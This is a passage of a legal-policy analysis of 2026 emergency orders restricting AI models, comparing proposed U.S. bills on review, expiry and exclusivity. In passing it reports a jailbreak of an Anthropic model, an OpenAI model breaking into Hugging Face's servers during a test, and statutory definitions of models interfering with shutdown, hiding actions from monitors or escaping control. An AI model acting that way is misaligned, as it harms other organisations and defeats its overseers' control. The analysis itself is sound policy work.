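| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours at most | None | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days, in return for commitments |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Launch day | None | Officials approved a broad release after 12 days |
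| Pentagon designation of Anthropic, section 3252 | Same day at several agencies | After 27 days | A judge struck it down after 181 days |
| Pentagon exclusion of Anthropic, section 4713 | Days | Refused | A court upheld it 200 days after Anthropic sued |
| Trade-deficit tariffs under IEEPA | Days | None; higher courts paused a ruling made after 56 days | The Supreme Court struck them down after 324 days |
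| WeChat and TikTok bans, 2020 | Main restrictions never took effect | After 44 and 52 days | President Biden revoked them after ten months |
| President's order against Ralls | Same day | None | An appeals court faulted the procedure after almost 22 months; Ralls still had to sell |
| Block on the sale of U.S. Steel | Same day | None | A new President allowed the sale after five months, with conditions |
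| Tornado Cash sanctions | Same day | None | An appeals court ruled against Treasury after more than 27 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Before publication | None | BIS dropped it after four months and repealed it after 22 |

Several of these endings do not prove that the government made a mistake. Commerce may have been right to act on June 12 and may have been satisfied by June 30, when Anthropic had a new filter in place. The U.S. Steel decision changed because a new President took office.

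When courts found a mistake, interim relief mattered more than the final judgment. Courts granted it within two months in the WeChat, TikTok and section 3252 cases. Without it, the importers, Ralls and the users of Tornado Cash waited from about eleven months to more than two years. No court took 17 days or less, the example's limit, to suspend an order already in force. Only officials acted that quickly, when they approved GPT-5.6 after 12 days and let selected organizations use Mythos 5 after 14.

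### Checks outside the courts

Approval by several departments takes hours or days, but it gives someone outside the first office a chance to notice a mistake. Commerce did not seek it in June. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble between Amazon's discovery and the letter, which left little time for anyone to object. Posner doubts that such internal checks can make a President stick to a decision he sees as against his interest, so they are better at catching errors than at stopping retaliation. Officials can also ignore them, as the Pentagon did with its risk assessment of Anthropic.

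Congress got information but no relief from the order for anyone. In a June 18 letter, four Members of Congress asked the Commerce Secretary twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested every model by the same standard. They offered to hear classified answers in private and requested a reply by June 26. Commerce partly relaxed the order that day, but nothing public shows that the letter was the reason.

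The July hearing put the lack of interagency review on the record. After the Hugging Face attack, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman asking for an explanation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Lawmakers had also introduced several bills, but Representative Lieu's office believed that none had produced real accountability by early August.

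Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can demand documents and question officials about classified work. They are therefore a natural check on a secret order, although they cannot suspend one. No inspector general is publicly known to have reviewed the June order. Their independence is in doubt because President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

The press did more. Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it, which let lawyers examine the legal grounds while the order was still in force. Criticism of the restrictions was mounting by June 29 (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*), and Commerce withdrew the order the next day. That timing fits Vermeule's account of public opinion, but Anthropic's talks with officials may explain it just as well. Reporters uncovered less about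 the framework for reviewing new models, much of which was still confidential in August (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

The largest developers probably gained the most from their bargaining power. Anthropic had daily access to officials during the shutdown, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted less than two weeks. The uncertainty still bothered the industry. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some companies missed the Biden administration's style of regulation.

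In September the White House announced an accord with AI companies and a new executive order on "super intelligence". The Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). That approach helps companies important enough to negotiate, but Legion, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, lacked the leverage to do so.

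## Laws that would pair fast orders with prompt review

A company without Anthropic's access to officials needs a right to be heard that doesn't depend on its importance. Some existing laws provide this right by letting an order take effect immediately but requiring a review within days. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would do something similar for AI models, and a third that would require developers to give the government access before release.

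### Two existing models

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificate that a pilot or airline needs to fly. An appeal normally puts the order on hold. If the FAA decides that an emergency requires immediate action, the order takes effect at once, and the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, to review that decision. The NTSB must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, it puts the order on hold. It must decide the full appeal within 60 days.

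This procedure separates the question of whether the FAA had to act before a hearing from the question of whether the pilot deserves to lose the certificate. The first is fairly narrow, and an outsider can answer it in a week, while the second can take longer.

Courts have their own fast order, the temporary restraining order. A judge can issue one without hearing from the person it restrains if the party requesting it swears to specific facts showing that irreparable harm would occur before a hearing could be held. Under the federal rules, the order expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it for a similar period. The restrained person can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. A private party usually has to put up money to cover the losses from a mistaken order, but the federal government does not.

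A law for AI models would have to settle the same details: what triggers an order, how much officials must prove, when the order expires and how soon someone must review it. Congress would also have to decide how to handle secret evidence, which rarely matters in a dispute over a pilot's certificate, and whether to compensate those harmed by mistaken orders.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has the most detailed emergency procedure of the three bills. Most of the bill covers published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, but Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

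Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, including cyber weapons; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping control.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which binds the developer on delivery. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally tell the developer about the problem and offer a chance to respond and fix it. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing when delivering the order. The order must describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the restriction and any fix that would solve the problem.

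The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner, and the Secretary cannot issue another like it unless the facts have materially changed.

After deciding on the hearing request, or if the developer does not make one, the Secretary can issue a final order lasting 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts.

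Judges have almost no role in the first stage. A developer would get a fairly quick hearing, but not from anyone independent of the Secretary, who signs the order and can pick the hearing officer. No court can review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary withdraws the provisional order first, apparently no court could ever decide whether it was lawful under the statute.

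The bill makes a narrow exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The exception may not cover a developer's claim that officials used a valid law to punish it for its speech, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. A court might hear that claim anyway, because judges expect Congress to be very clear before it shuts out constitutional claims, but the two sides could spend much of the 45 days arguing about whether the court can hear it.

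Review is much better once an order is final. The developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can set the order aside as arbitrary and capricious, a ground that export control law currently rules out.

The emergency power would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Commerce could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it would fall outside the bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for letting the government see a great deal but "only act on large events". For example, developers would have to report a stolen model within 72 hours even if nobody had been harmed. Commerce could then order an outside assessment of one of the largest developers, but could restrict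 the model only if the theft created an imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still there in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democrats, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

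### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the bill as creating a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous".

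The text would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after determining that a "covered incident" had already happened outside structured testing. Covered incidents would include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in economic damage would also count.

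Under this bill, the developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary, whose department issued the order, would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The aviation law sets the same two periods, but an independent board answers the request and can put the order on hold.

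The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify how quickly the court must rule or what standard it should apply. It sets no expiry date for an order. Officials would have to report their determination to Congress, but the bill does not expressly require them to give the developer their reasons.

The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified as a covered incident because it grew out of a structured test, though officials could argue that breaking into another company's servers falls outside such a test. The bill also applies only to companies that make the technology available to others, and the main model in the attack was for OpenAI's internal research. The bill's text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed what happened.

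Supporters say the bill would help the industry by making customers more willing to trust AI. In a statement released by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, head of The AI Policy Network, compared the bill to the brakes that let drivers go fast. Part of that argument would hold even if no official ever issued an emergency order, because the bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model or cut off particular users.

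### Senator Warner's bill and later proposals

The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of officials and outside experts to identify capabilities that pose a serious risk. It would also require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, whereas Executive Order 14409 only invites them to share one.

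A developer would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. If it failed to do so, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

The bill's section on testing does not provide for emergency orders or mention judicial review. A developer could contest the need to list a model on a federal registry, but the section has no special appeal against the NSA's findings. Those findings would not block a release, because the NSA's security guidance would be voluntary. But a late developer would be fined for each day the model was on the market without that guidance, so delays by the NSA could increase the fine.

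In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

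On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). California had published recommendations for mandatory standards the day before. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticized state and federal proposals for allowing emergency shutdowns without defining the triggers well enough. The criticism is only partly fair to the FRONTIER Act, which gives figures for deaths and damage but does not specify how likely the harm must be. Officials would disagree most about that likelihood.

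For Warner's bill, the table covers only the section on testing.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Attorney General |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Release without 21 days' access for the NSA |
| Proof | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | A determination, with no stated standard | A violation of the access rule |
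| Expiry | At most 45 days; final orders 90 days, renewable | None | No emergency order |
| First review | By Commerce, within 30 days of a request | By Homeland Security, within 5 days of a request | None; 7 days to comply |
| Court review | After a final order; schedule within 10 days | D.C. Circuit, with no deadline | Silent |
| Secret evidence | Developer sees everything Commerce relied on | Silent | Clearances for board members; silent on disputes |
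| Compensation | None | None | None |
| Limits older powers | Partly | Silent | Silent |

### Orders short of a shutdown

The June 2026 letter restricted two whole models, although the reported problem was one way of getting help with software flaws. Both House bills would allow milder restrictions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require orders to be proportionate to the incident. Officials would also have to consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability or move users to an earlier version. They would have to weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, since a sudden shutdown could badly harm a hospital or power company that relies on a model.

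The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce restrict particular users, uses or means of access. Commerce could also apply a restriction only while a safeguard is missing. For example, it could have ordered Anthropic to stop Fable 5 from helping with software vulnerabilities until it had a filter against the reported jailbreak. The Secretary would not have to begin with the mildest order that would work, but would have to lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

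Milder orders are not always practical. Anthropic's new filter also blocked some harmless programming requests, and a developer may need days to separate a dangerous use from ordinary ones. A short, full suspension could be reasonable during that time if the order requires officials to narrow the suspension once the developer can separate them.

Developers have asked for some of this themselves. Before the June order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe models. Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models* reports that he also proposed stress tests by independent auditors, fines based on a company's revenue, and rules that would become stricter as AI grew more capable. OpenAI has asked for mandatory evaluations, a more limited request, since a government can require a test without having the power to act on the result.

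The FRONTIER Act meets only some of Amodei's conditions. It would require regular assessments by licensed outside organizations, which would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the Secretary could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. The Secretary would need only to consult the bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, which is weak protection against the political favouritism Amodei wanted to prevent.

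### June 12, 2026 under the two House bills

It is not certain that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 crossed the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. If they did, and the Act had been law on June 12, the Commerce Department would have needed to conclude that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The public evidence of a few minor flaws and one demonstration of an exploit falls well short of that standard, though officials may have known more.

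They would also have had to address Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could produce the same demonstration. On help with weapons, the bill counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. Another clause excludes risks from publicly accessible information, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. Commerce could cite that clause to argue that Congress did not want the existence of one dangerous model to excuse another.

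Officials would probably not have issued an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. Researchers had found a jailbreak, but nothing public suggests that it had caused enough harm to count as a covered incident or that either model had escaped control. The last column of the table assumes that officials stretched the definition and issued an order anyway. The FRONTIER Act column assumes that Anthropic made its requests on June 13, the day after receiving the order.

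| Date | What happened | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Letter arrived; both models went offline | Order binds, with its basis and conditions for lifting it | Order binds, and Anthropic can petition the D.C. Circuit |
| June 14 | No formal step | No deadline | Last day to ask for reconsideration |
| June 15 | First technical meeting | Commerce must have sent Congress the order | No deadline |
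| June 19 | Talks continued | No deadline | Homeland Security's answer due |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 returned for listed organizations | No deadline | No deadline |
| June 27 | Talks continued | Answer due on a request to lift the order | No deadline |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the order | Order still in force unless lifted | Order still in force unless lifted |
| July 13 | Both models available | Hearing decision due | No deadline |
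| July 20 | Both models available | Provisional order lapses at the latest, if Commerce met the July 13 deadline | No deadline |
| August 11 | Both models available | No deadline | Last day to petition the D.C. Circuit |

The FRONTIER Act would have changed the first evening of the shutdown more than its length. Anthropic would have been told in writing the basis for the order and any fix that would solve the problem. Sacks says officials had already asked for a fix, and Commerce might have treated that request as the required warning. The order would not have needed to mention foreigners, so Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality would not have forced it to switch off the models.

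Commerce would also have had less bargaining power. The bill requires the Secretary to lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in the order, so Commerce would have found it harder to ask for commitments about future models. But the bill does not forbid a side agreement, and a company losing money every day might still sign one.

A hearing decision on July 13 would have come too late, since Commerce withdrew the order on June 30. Thirty days is also longer than the roughly 17 days available to correct a mistake in the earlier cost example. No judge could have considered an ordinary challenge before Commerce issued a final order.

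The AI Kill Switch Act would have allowed a petition to the D.C. Circuit on the first day. The judges could have suspended the order, but they might not have acted quickly. In Anthropic's challenge to one of the Pentagon's exclusions, the same court took 30 days to refuse a suspension.

Neither bill would have given Legion, Anthropic's customer, a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least have required Anthropic to tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable. An aviation-style review would have helped both companies more. If Anthropic had asked an independent board on June 14 whether the emergency was real, the board would have had to answer by June 19, eleven days before Commerce withdrew the order.

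### Secret evidence, expertise and overuse

Judges can close a hearing, so officials would not have to explain a security threat in open court. In criminal cases, a 1980 law lets judges approve an unclassified summary in place of secret documents. Lawyers with security clearances have also read classified evidence on behalf of Guantánamo detainees. A developer's engineers could respond to a summary of a jailbreak while a cleared lawyer examined the intelligence about who was using it.

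The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" for the hearing, with no exception for classified material. An official whose best evidence was an intercepted message would have to either reveal it to the company or not rely on it. The bill already allows classified annexes for Congress and redactions in published orders, so its sponsors could easily add a similar provision for hearings.

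Most judges know little about AI. The aviation model avoids part of that problem by sending the first appeal to specialists. Warner's board would include independent technical experts with security clearances, and Congress could have such a panel check emergencies within days. The panel would have to exclude anyone who worked for the developer or its rivals, and the bill already requires a conflict-of-interest policy.

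Judges could then focus on whether officials had followed their own methods. The FRONTIER Act supports this by requiring a technical assessment before a final order, but only if Commerce has published methods that apply. A Secretary who published none would avoid the duty, so the bill should set a deadline for Commerce to publish them.

Overuse is harder to prevent. In June 2026 lawyers could argue that Commerce was stretching export law. A statute written for AI shutdowns would remove much of that legal doubt, so officials might use it more freely. The FRONTIER Act's high threshold, ban on repeated provisional orders and twice-yearly reports to Congress would all discourage overuse.

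The limit on renewals is the weakest of these. Presidents have renewed emergencies under IEEPA for decades with little more than an annual notice. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring fresh findings for a renewal and letting a developer challenge it in court. Congress could go further and require a judge's approval for an order to continue beyond, say, 180 days.

Neither House bill would compensate a developer for a mistaken order, so officials could impose large losses at no cost to their budgets. Full compensation might make officials too timid when a threat was real, and would be very expensive if the order shut down a leading model. A fairer compromise would be to compensate developers, up to a fixed limit, only when a court found that officials lacked adequate evidence.

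### The exclusivity problem

The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause to stop officials from ignoring its procedure and using an older power instead. If no covered incident had happened, Homeland Security could not act under the bill, but Commerce could still send an is-informed letter the same day. Because the bill's limits would apply only to officials who chose to use it, its careful procedure would achieve little.

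Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the "exclusive means" for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. The clause covers actions whose purpose or effect is to restrict a model, so it might apply to informal requests as well as signed orders.

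But the clause depends on the government's reason for acting. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and the Pentagon cited risks to its supply chain. Officials could argue that neither was a claim of imminent catastrophe, so the clause left their older powers in place. Anthropic could answer by quoting Sacks, who had called the jailbroken model a cyberweapon. A court might then consider the government's real reason rather than the one in the letter, but the developer would need evidence of it, and most officials are less open about their reasons than Sacks was.

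Congress could instead make the new procedure the only way officials can order a model taken away from the American public, whatever reason they give. That rule would be much harder to avoid, but it would need exceptions, because the government has good reasons to control exports of model weights, block payments from a hostile state and choose what software its own soldiers use. Each exception would give officials a possible way around the procedure, so Congress would have to write them narrowly.

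The President would also have to sign the clause, or Congress would have to override a veto. An administration that can already restrict a model by letter has little to gain from giving up that power.
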